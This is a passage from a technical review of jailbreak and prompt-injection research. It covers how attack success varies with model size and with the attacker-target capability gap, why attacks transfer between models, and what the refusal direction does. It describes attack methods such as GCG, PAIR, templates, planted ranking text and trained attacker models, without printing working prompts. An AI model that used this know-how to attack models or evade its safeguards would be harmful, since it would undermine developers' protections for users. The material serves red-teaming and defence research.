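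A tester who can send only plain requests to the large model could use a smaller model's results to estimate the attack's effect. Adding Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 42 points to the 72-billion-parameter model's 1.8% on plain requests gives a forecast of 44%. Using the shift in log-odds instead gives about 17%, which is still too high but much closer to the true 12.6%. The same log-odds calculation from the smallest Qwen gives 25%, twice the true figure, so the shift isn't constant enough to rely on.

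The models in this table differ in more than size. Pal ran the models below eight billion parameters on a single graphics processor with their weights compressed to four bits, and used hosted versions of the large ones. The two groups also had different sampling settings, and the Llama models come from two generations. The study didn't run any model both ways, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from compression and hosting.

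The judge was also less reliable on small models. Almost a third of the replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B were neither a clear refusal nor clear help. To see how much this could matter, Pal subtracted all such replies from the success rates. Excluding Phi-3.5-mini, the small models still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones, so unclear replies alone don't explain the gap.

Phi-3.5-mini's results are a good reason not to judge a model's vulnerability to these templates by its size. The model has only 3.8 billion parameters, but the templates succeeded on it 25.4% of the time, less than half the rate for the slightly smaller Llama and well below the 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters.

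The choice of attack matters as well. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with three methods and allowed up to ten steps each. PAIR, one of the methods, uses an attacker model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The last column compares the smallest and largest models:

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase in compute for 50% success |
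|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% | 20 times |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| Templates | 99% | 98% | 94% | 2.8 times |

A tester using GCG would conclude that larger size gives real protection, but with either of the other attacks the three models look almost equally vulnerable. The design is better controlled than Pal's because the team ran all three sizes itself, with ten random seeds. But when success rates are so close to 100%, any difference between the models is hard to see, and a weaker template attack might have revealed one.

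Most of the twentyfold increase in compute for GCG comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance, since every model faced the same number of steps.

The method in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) eventually succeeded on every model in the 12 families tested, but larger models generally took more rounds. A 100% success rate at every size can therefore hide a large difference in how many rounds the attack needed.

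Vulnerability doesn't always rise or fall steadily with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks succeeded more often on the mid-sized models in three families (the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma) than on their smaller or larger relatives. A tester who extrapolated from the small and mid-sized models would have wrongly expected the largest to be the most vulnerable.

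These findings are hard to reconcile with HarmBench's flat result. Pal's success rates for Qwen2.5 fall from 51% to 13% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Mazeika and colleagues found no trend. Developers may have started to put more safety work into their large models, or the compression of Pal's small models may explain part of the fall. In Lee and colleagues' transfer tests, however, more attacks succeeded against Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. So far, there is good evidence that very small chat models tend to be easier to attack, but not that robustness improves reliably from medium to large models.

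### Prompt injections can work better on larger models

For prompt injection, the opposite trend is plausible because larger models are usually better at following instructions, and that may include an attacker's. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, using models that sort search results by relevance. The model first picked which of two documents better matched a query. The team then planted text in the rejected document and counted the attack as a success if the model switched to it.

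They used two kinds of planted text. One simply commands the model to choose the document. The other changes the criterion, by redefining what counts as relevant. These are the success rates with the text at the end of the document, each based on 4,096 comparisons:

| Model | Direct command | Changed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
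| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |

In Gemma, both attacks mostly work better on larger models. In Qwen3, the direct command works on almost every model, while the changed criterion's success rate jumps from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 98% at 14 billion. A tester who had tried the changed criterion only on the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models would have dismissed it as harmless, although it controls the larger ones almost completely. Testing the smallest Qwen3 model would have given a better warning, because the attack works better on it than on either of those two.

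The low attack success rates on the one-billion-parameter Gemma probably reflect inability to do the task rather than real security, because even without an attack it ranked documents much worse than an ordinary keyword search. But inability can't explain every low rate. The direct command worked in only about 4% of comparisons on both sizes of Flan-T5, an older family with a different architecture, and the smaller Flan-T5 ranked documents as well as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

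Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks damaged a full ranking and concluded that the damage was greater for larger, more capable models. This is partly because those models ranked better before the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3's ranking quality without an attack rose from 0.55 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.72 at 32 billion. With the direct command at the end of the irrelevant documents, it was between 0.14 and 0.18 at every size.

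Other tests of prompt injection show no simple trend. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used the same 480 prompts on five sizes of Qwen2.5. Among the models that could do the underlying task reliably, the attack success rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the larger model ran with compressed weights and a gap of 4.5 points on 480 prompts could easily be noise.

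*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models on attacks selected from more than 194,000 that people had written for a security game. The attacks targeted ten imaginary applications, such as a coding assistant, at three levels of defence. Size did not correlate with security, but better reasoning helped. The models come from many developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size within any one family.

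How an application presents outside text to a model can matter more than the model's size. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections from real web pages over 5,200 runs and found that they succeeded much more often when the software had reduced the page to plain text. With raw page code, many runs failed because the model produced no usable output. A comparison between sizes should therefore use the format the real application will use and record how often each model completes the task when not under attack.

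## Attack success and the capability gap between attacker and target

A suffix search or a fixed template has no conversational skill, so the experiments on model families could hold the attack constant while the target grew. When a language model writes the attack, its abilities also matter. It may succeed against a small target because it is more capable than that target, and fail against a large one because it is less capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, and found that success depends heavily on which is more capable and by how much.

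### More than 600 pairings

The team tested attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at getting the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. All four attack methods, including PAIR, use a language model to imitate a human red-teamer.

The attackers were models with their refusals removed, because a safety-trained model might decline to write an attack and the tester would mistake this for a lack of skill. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025) found, in more than 6,000 conversations where the attackers could still refuse, that the more often an attacker refused, the less harmful the target's replies were (a correlation of −0.93).

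Panfilov's team measured a model's capability by the share of questions it got right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Attack success, averaged over targets, rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Against a given target, success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Attackers that scored high on the exam's social-science questions also tended to succeed more often, which fits the idea that these attacks work by persuasion.

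The February 2026 revision of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) changed "laws" in the title to "trends", a more modest word that suits the evidence better.

### The formula

The formula works in log-odds, written logit(p), like the last column of Pal's table of jailbreak templates. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 on the exam counts about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.68. The capability gap is then

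gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and for the median target

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Take an attacker that scores 0.30 and a target that scores 0.60:

1. The attacker's logit is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.847, and the target's is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.405.
2. The gap is −0.847 − 0.405 = −1.252.
3. The logit of the attack success rate is 1.73 × (−1.252) − 0.79 = −2.96.
4. Converting back gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.96), or about 5%.

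If both models have the same score, whatever it is, the gap is zero and only the −0.79 is left:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 80% |

These rates allow 25 tries per request. If every try were independent and every request equally hard, 31% would correspond to about 1.5% per try, and allowing 250 tries would raise the 5% in the first row to 40%. Neither assumption is realistic, since some requests are much easier than others and PAIR uses its failed tries to improve later ones. Still, the −0.79 would be different with another number of tries.

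### The forecast for a human attacker

Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how a human red-teamer would do against stronger models. They give the human a score of 0.898, which is the published estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the older and easier exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. For the median target, the formula gives:

| Target's score | Predicted ASR for a human at 0.898 |
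|---|---|
| 0.60 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

On this forecast, people would break most models that score well below them on the exam and hardly any that score well above them. The direction is plausible because human red-teamers rarely succeeded against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's prompt-injection scenarios.

The numbers are much less reliable, because the formula is very sensitive at the top of the scale. If the human score were 0.95 instead of 0.898, the forecast against a target at 0.90 would be 62%, about twice as high. Nobody knows which figure is better, or whether an exam score is a sensible way to describe a person who has spent years breaking language models. A few mislabelled exam questions could also move a high-scoring target's score enough to change the forecast a lot. And a human attacker's capability isn't necessarily fixed, since people can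 use a strong model to help them.

### A weak attacker's failure is poor evidence of safety

A low attack success rate can look reassuring when it is mostly due to the developer's choice of attacker. Suppose a developer uses an attacker that scores 0.30 to test a model that scores 0.60, and the attack succeeds on 5% of requests. For the same target, the formula predicts 31% with an attacker at 0.60 and 71% with one at 0.80.

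A weak attacker is also bad at telling a safer model from a less safe one. Imagine two targets with the same exam score of 0.60. Target A is the median target, and target B has had better safety training, which lowers the constant in its formula from −0.79 to −1.79. These are the expected results on 50 requests:

| Attacker's score | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5% (2 or 3 requests) | 2% (1 request) |
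| 0.60 | 31% (16 requests) | 14% (7 requests) |
| 0.80 | 71% (36 requests) | 48% (24 requests) |

The targets differ by one or two requests with the weakest attacker, a gap that could easily be luck, and by about twelve with the strongest.

In principle, a developer can use the formula to predict a stronger attacker's success rate from a weak attacker's results, but the error is large. In about four out of five tests of 50 requests against target A, the attacker at 0.30 will succeed on between one and four. If it succeeds on one, the forecast for an attacker at 0.80 is 49%, and if it succeeds on four, the forecast is 81%. Both forecasts assume the slope of 1.73 is exactly right for this target, which the developer can't know from a single attacker.

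The gap also matters when a tester uses a small model as a proxy for a large target. Suppose the attacker scores 0.60, the proxy 0.30 and the target 0.80. The formula predicts an attack success rate of 80% on the proxy and 8% on the target, so the large model seems about ten times safer. For an attacker that scores 0.93, the formula predicts 80% on the target too. If the tester uses the same attacker on both models, much of the apparent difference in safety may reflect the wider gap.

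Even a capable attacker can miss weaknesses if the tester runs it with only one set of settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared many variants of the same attack, PAIR among them, and found that the best single variant failed on some prompts that others broke. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses that the best variant exposed will leave others in place.

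A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a weak attacker gets a strong model to comply, the vulnerability is real, and more capable attackers can presumably find it too.

The formula implies that attacks on models already in use should succeed more often over time, even if nobody invents a new method, because those models' scores stay fixed while the best freely available attackers improve. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, points to a related danger from prompts that transfer between models. It tested prompts written against one group of models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, on three others. Some prompts that had failed on a well-defended source still worked on a less well-defended target, and the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

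### Four early Llama models

Attackers do far worse against four early Llama models than the capability gap predicts. The team fitted a separate line for each target. For an attacker that scores 0.62, the line for Llama-2-7B gives a success rate of about 12%, and the line for Llama-2-70B gives about 14%. Both models score well below 0.62, and the general formula predicts a success rate of at least 31% against any target that scores no higher than the attacker.

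By contrast, the line for Qwen2.5-7B puts the same attacker's success rate at 99%. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but the success rates differ by 87 percentage points, and Llama 2, the less capable model, is the more resistant. The obvious explanation is safety training. Llama 2 also resisted most of the adversarial suffixes in Meade and colleagues' retest, which needed no attacker model, so its resistance isn't limited to conversational attacks.

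The formula uses median values, so four odd targets out of 29 hardly affect it. But they matter a lot to someone testing a new model, who can't tell from its exam score whether it will behave like Qwen2.5 or like Llama 2. The formula gives a reasonable guess about an unknown model from the same population, and results from actual attacks on the model should quickly replace that guess.

### One exam for two skills

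The formula uses the same exam to measure how well one model attacks and how well another defends. These could be quite different skills. Attacking takes persuasion and a sense of what the target will fall for. Defending takes the ability to see where a conversation is heading, and also the training to stop. A more general formula would give each side its own weight:

logit(ASR) = a × logit(attacker's score) − d × logit(target's score) + c

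The gap formula is the special case in which a and d are both 1.73, so equal increases in attacker and target capability cancel exactly.

The evidence for a is much better than the evidence for d. When the team fits a line to one target, the target's score is the same for every point, so the slope only shows how attack success changes with the attacker. Testing whether a more capable target is harder to attack by the same factor requires comparing targets. If it is, the constants of the separate lines (−0.79 in the median case) should show no trend with the target's capability.

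Within every family except Vicuna, the constant rises with the size of the target. An attacker that matches its target in capability therefore does better when the target is large than when it is small, which offsets part of the protection that the large model should get from its higher score. The forecast for humans holds the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable, so it relies on d, the less certain of the two weights. If the constant keeps rising in future models, human success will fall more slowly than forecast.

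The sample for estimating the effect of the target's capability is also smaller than the 600 pairings suggest. It consists of 29 target models, many of them from the same families. Each target appears in about twenty pairings, but its safety training is the same in all of them.

### Later tests, and an attack with the opposite trend

Nobody seems to have refitted the formula to the models of 2026. The closest thing to an independent test is by Nathanson and colleagues, who used parameter counts instead of exam scores. They tested models from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, with requests from a different collection (JailbreakBench) and three language models as judges. The harmfulness of the target's replies rose with the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio, with a correlation of 0.51.

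That points in the same direction, but a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Scores varied more between attackers than between targets, which again suggests that the evidence is stronger for the attacker's side of the gap. Attackers' refusals also had a strong effect, so if the small attackers in the sample refused more often than the large ones, some of the apparent effect of size is really an effect of refusal.

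In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues tested much stronger attackers, giving four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine targets over several turns of conversation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey since updated, gives the overall success rate as 97.14%. That figure can hardly be an average over the 36 pairings of attacker and target, because one of the four attackers, Qwen3 235B, generally failed. It must count a request as a success if some of the pairings succeeded.

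Qwen3 235B is a large and capable model, so its failure counts against any theory that ranks attackers by general ability alone. It doesn't refute the formula, because this team hadn't removed the attackers' refusals, and a capable model may be unwilling to attack or bad at keeping to the plan. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant. Its exam score is unlikely to explain such a large lead over other strong models, and its developer's safety training is a more plausible explanation.

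Some attacks work better as the target gets more capable. If an attacker writes a request in a cipher or some other transformed form, a model that can't decode it will give a harmless reply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a capability threshold that researchers have repeatedly found for such attacks. Below it, the attacks fail for reasons unrelated to safety, and above it they succeed unless the safety training also covered the transformed form. The changed-criterion injection that rarely worked on Qwen3-8B but nearly always worked on Qwen3-14B may be a similar case. Panfilov's formula comes from attacks that imitate human conversation, so a tester who applied it to encoded requests could wrongly predict that they succeed less often as the target gets more capable.

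### Attackers that training has made better than their exam scores

The formula is based on attacks by general-purpose models, and Panfilov and colleagues accept that a model trained specifically to attack may do better than it predicts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes examples called "investigator agents", which learn by reinforcement learning to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. Investigators with only one billion parameters succeeded against much larger models.

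The GPT-2 attackers of Lee and colleagues are a more extreme case. GPT-2 would do little better than guess on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, so we assume it scores 0.10. Against a target that scores 0.60, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.5%. But after a GPT-2 attacker was trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 65% of its prompts succeeded against GPT-4o.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because that attacker could choose its own subjects, while Panfilov's attackers had to get answers to 50 preset requests. But a real attacker may also be free to choose among goals, and the gap between 0.5% and 65% is so wide that some of it could remain even after a large correction.

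General ability thus no longer predicts skill at attacking once attackers are trained. A developer can't assume that a model is safe from people who have only weaker models, and a red team with a modest computing budget may do better to train a small attacker than to prompt a somewhat larger one. OpenAI's GPT-Red is also a trained attacker, but on a far larger scale.

### Why HarmBench found no effect of size

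Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness within a model family didn't depend on size. That seems to contradict a formula in which more capable targets are harder to attack, since the larger members of a family are normally the more capable ones. The lines fitted to single targets resolve much of the conflict. These are the approximate rates they give for an attacker that scores 0.62:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
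|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 99% (7B) | 94% (72B) |
| Llama 2 | 12% (7B) | 14% (70B) |

The differences within each family are much smaller than the difference between the families. Anyone who attacked these four models with one strong attacker and compared percentages would report, as Mazeika's team did, that attack success depends heavily on the model's family and hardly at all on its size.

The gap between the two Qwen figures is larger than it looks, however. The difference between 99% and 94% is about 1.8 in log-odds, close to the difference of about 2.0 in Pal's results with jailbreak templates on the same two models. The match is rough because the 99% is rounded, but the larger Qwen may well be harder to attack by a similar factor in both experiments. A strong attacker with 25 tries hides this difference because it succeeds in nearly every case on both models, while a weaker attack makes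 it easier to see. The Llama 2 models show no such difference.

Capability also differs from parameter count. Developers have learned to get higher exam scores from models of the same size, so a small recent model can outscore a much larger old one. When Panfilov's team compares targets across the whole range of scores, it is partly comparing generations of models. Safety training also changes between generations, because the developers of recent models have had longer to study jailbreaks and have more examples to train on. A fall in attack success on the more capable targets may therefore be due to their capability, their safety training, or both, and observing finished models can't separate these causes.

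Howe and colleagues found mixed results for models without safety training, which is a reason to give that training a good share of the credit. To separate its effect from that of capability, researchers would have to give models of different capability the same safety training, then test each against attackers ranging from much weaker than the target to much stronger.

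## Why some attacks carry over: similar representations and the refusal direction

The capability gap helps to predict how often attacks will succeed on a target, but not which prompts will. A tester who replays prompts from a small model on a large one also needs to know why some work on both and others don't. One of the two main explanations is that models which represent text in similar ways tend to have the same weaknesses. The other is that a prompt's success depends on how far it suppresses a pattern of activity inside the model that leads it to refuse. Testing either explanation properly requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

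### Measuring how alike two models are

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares models by looking at which prompts have similar activations within each one. Comparing two models' activations number by number would be meaningless, because the lists can differ in length and the tenth number needn't mean the same thing in both.

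They took 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations for the last token of each, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For every prompt they found the 100 others with the closest activations, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is then

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) ÷ (neighbour links found in either model)

In a simplified example with three neighbours per prompt, one model's nearest neighbours to a request for a bread recipe are requests about cake, pizza and soup, and the other's are about cake, pizza and yeast. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the overlap for this prompt is 0.5. With the 100 neighbours per prompt used in the actual measure, a similarity of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 on average, and 0.42 means about 59, whereas two models with unrelated representations would share about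 one.

The team measured similarity on harmless prompts so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect it. They also chose the depth in the network at which similarity best predicted transfer, which probably makes the results look a little stronger than they are.

### Twenty models and 10,329 jailbreaks

The study covered 20 safety-trained chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreaks to the 313 StrongREJECT questions. The jailbreaks included role-play, ciphers and ready-made adversarial suffixes. Each model answered every input ten times, for about two million replies in total. A language model then scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

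Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength as the mean of its ten scores and its success as the highest score. A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a tester who sampled a single reply could easily have recorded the wrong result.

To measure transfer, the team checked whether a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a success if at least one of the ten replies scored 0.5 or more. They used a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success was stronger on the source than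 every failure. Here is an invented example:

| Jailbreak | Strength on source | Succeeds on target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | No |
| C | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. A was stronger than all three failures, and C was stronger than D and E but weaker than B. The AUROC is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. Pairs with very similar representations never had a low AUROC, but AUROC varied widely among dissimilar pairs and was high for some of them. In this sample, then, high similarity was enough for transfer but not necessary.

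Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the points lay much closer to a straight line, and Angell and colleagues conclude that the relation gets stronger with scale. But six models, which form only 15 pairs, are limited evidence for that conclusion. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the few same-family pairs could account for much of the slope.

In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and acknowledged that similarity might stand in for something else. An audience member pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond completely differently to harmful requests. This is a fair objection to using similarity alone. The result holds for models that have all had safety training, so a tester still needs to check whether a proxy's safety training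 resembles the target's.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many attacks transfer. If only one jailbreak in a hundred works on the target, and it was the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1. The score depends partly on how well each jailbreak works on models in general, not just on how similar the two models are. A good role-play prompt works on many models and an obscure cipher on few, so even two quite different models will rank the 33 jailbreaks somewhat alike.

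The 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to ordinary language drawing on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Part of the difference may be that some models can't decode the ciphers.

### Training one model to resemble another

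A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell's team tried to change the similarity. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. The students never saw the other model's answers to harmful requests. When Qwen-2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

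Transfer also rose. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained student worked better on the model it imitated than jailbreaks that were strong on the untrained student. New suffixes optimised on the trained students also transferred better, although the gain was marginal for the smallest student.

This is causal evidence, since the team intervened on the student and transfer went up, but it is weaker evidence that similar representations were the reason. In the test with the fixed set of jailbreaks, the prompts and the target stayed the same, and the intervention changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student.

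AIM, a role-play jailbreak, had a strength of almost 0.9 on the original Qwen-2.5-7B but was weak on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Qwen was then trained to imitate. After training, Qwen began to refuse AIM prompts too. They would then have dropped off its list of strong jailbreaks, raising the average success of the remaining prompts on Llama. Qwen may have become a better proxy because it learned Llama's pattern of refusals, whether or not the two models came to share a deeper flaw.

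Further training of any kind might also have made the student more robust. When someone at the talk raised this possibility, Angell replied that there might not be enough evidence to tell the explanations apart. A student trained the same way on a third model's answers would be a good control.

Three pairs with one training run each are also too few to estimate how large the effect usually is. Meade's team found that suffixes optimised on their imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat hardly worked on the original. Angell and colleagues found that this kind of training barely changed how similar two models from the same family were, perhaps because they were already about as alike as they could get.

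### The direction that leads to refusal

The other explanation starts from a finding about how chat models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

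The result is a list of numbers as long as the activations, and it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers removed the component along this direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them.

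Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some adversarial suffixes transfer. On each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it hadn't been optimised for, which made 990,000 combinations per model. They tested transfer between only one pair of models, so most of their evidence is about transfer between requests within the same model.

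They related success to three quantities:

- refusal connectivity, which is how far the plain request already points along the refusal direction
- suffix push, which is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction
- orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (3, 2) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (1, 0). A request with activation (3, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 3. If a suffix moves the activation to (1, 4), the push is 3 − 1 = 2 and the orthogonal shift is 4 − 1 = 3.

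The table shows the factor by which the odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. These factors are converted from the team's regression coefficients. The last row gives the share of the variation that the three quantities explain together.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
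| Refusal connectivity | × 0.28 | × 0.01 | × 0.25 | × 0.84 (may be chance) |
| Suffix push | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Attacks with a larger push succeed more often on every model, and the effect is very large on three of them. Similarity of meaning between the two requests explains surprisingly little of the variation, at most 5%. On Llama-3.2-1B, where the fewest attacks succeeded, the three quantities explain only 19%, the lowest share for any model, which is a drawback for applying this account to well-defended targets.

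The link between push and success is also partly to be expected. The refusal direction tracks whether a model is about to refuse, so a suffix that gets the model to comply will almost inevitably have reduced activation along that direction. A better test is to increase the push and see whether success rises. Ball and colleagues altered GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push on Llama-3.2-1B. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations, or from 1.4% to 2.1%. When they gave push much more weight, the rate fell below the original 1.4%. Push therefore seems to help cause success, but the effect was small in absolute terms, and the experiment didn't test whether the new suffixes transferred better to another model.

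### From the better-defended model to the weaker one

The refusal direction may explain why suffixes transferred better from Llama-3.2-1B, the better-defended model, to Qwen-2.5-3B than the reverse. A suffix needs a large push to overcome a strong tendency to refuse, and that push may be more than enough for a model that refuses less firmly. Within the Llama-to-Qwen results, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. There were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to analyse.

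A simpler explanation is that Qwen is easy to break with almost any suffix. On the 20 requests in the GCG experiment, even suffixes optimised on Llama-3.2-1B worked on it only 1.4% of the time, so suffixes from Qwen were unlikely to do well there, however good they were. To find out whether a well-defended source produces better suffixes, researchers would have to try both sets on a third model.

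Similarity between two models' representations can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Angell's team averaged the AUROC over the two directions, so their results can't show the asymmetry. But their other factor, the strength of a jailbreak on the source model, fits the asymmetry reasonably well. A prompt that is strong against a well-defended model has passed a harder test than one that is strong against a poorly defended model.

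Attacks that are strong on the source model don't always transfer well, though. *JailBound* compared two sets of prompts found on Qwen2.5-14B. One came from the points where the search had attacked the source most aggressively, and the other from points it rated as highly sensitive for safety. The aggressive set transferred less well to every target, for example 43.9% against 56.5% on Llama-3.2-1B. Overfitting is a likely cause, as in the 2023 suffix experiments. An optimised prompt may owe its strength to being fitted to the source, whereas a prompt written for no particular model can be strong because it exploits a common weakness.

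How well defended a model is also depends on the attack, so a model that resists one kind may be a poor choice of tough proxy for another. Llama-3.2-1B resisted suffixes well in Ball's experiments, but averaged over the two *JailBound* sets, attacks on it succeeded about 50% of the time, as often as on Qwen3.5-4B and nearly twice as often as on Llama-3.2-3B.

### Do all jailbreaks work in the same way?

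The two explanations are compatible. If two models represent text similarly, a suffix that pushes one away from refusal will presumably push the other too. But Ball's team didn't measure how similar their models were, and Angell's team didn't measure how far suffixes push a model away from refusal, so the connection is still a guess.

They also rest on different attacks. The evidence about push comes from gibberish suffixes, whereas role-play prompts transferred best in Angell's study. Angell suspects that role-play works by a different mechanism, setting the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. However, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a vector they extracted from one class of jailbreaks also made the model more resistant to classes with quite different wording, which suggests that the attacks share at least part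 of their mechanism.

Refusal looks more complicated than it did in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although the safety-related ones were close together and all 11 shared a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. If refusal has several components, an optimiser may find a suffix that suppresses only the ones the small model depends on. The suffix would then fail on a large model that depends on others. This would explain many failed transfers, but it is a conjecture.

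A tester can't use a small model's refusal direction in calculations about a large one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that alter a language model's activations directly instead of its prompt. These attacks jailbroke the models they were built for but failed on others. Each model arranges its activations differently, so an attack has to be in text, which every model accepts as input, to have much chance of carrying over.

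### Models with the same training and different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used small models to test how good a proxy could be if a tester matched everything about the target's training. They started with one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, three times on each. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang's team then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

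They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 replies to each and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models. They also checked how often the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best on the other:

| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Same best template |
|---|---|---|
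| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 27% |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 | not given |

Chang and colleagues found that changing the random seed affected which jailbreaks worked far more than changing the order of safety training did. Changing the data as well as the seed made little further difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models share weaknesses mainly because they learned from the same text, although they didn't measure how similar the models' representations were.

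A small proxy usually comes from a different pretraining run from its target, so it would probably miss some of the target's weaknesses even if its data and safety training were identical. The exact correlations may not hold for large models. The effect was similar at 150 and 300 million parameters, but the largest models tested had a billion. The main judge also checked only for refusal, so it counted a useless answer as a failure to refuse.

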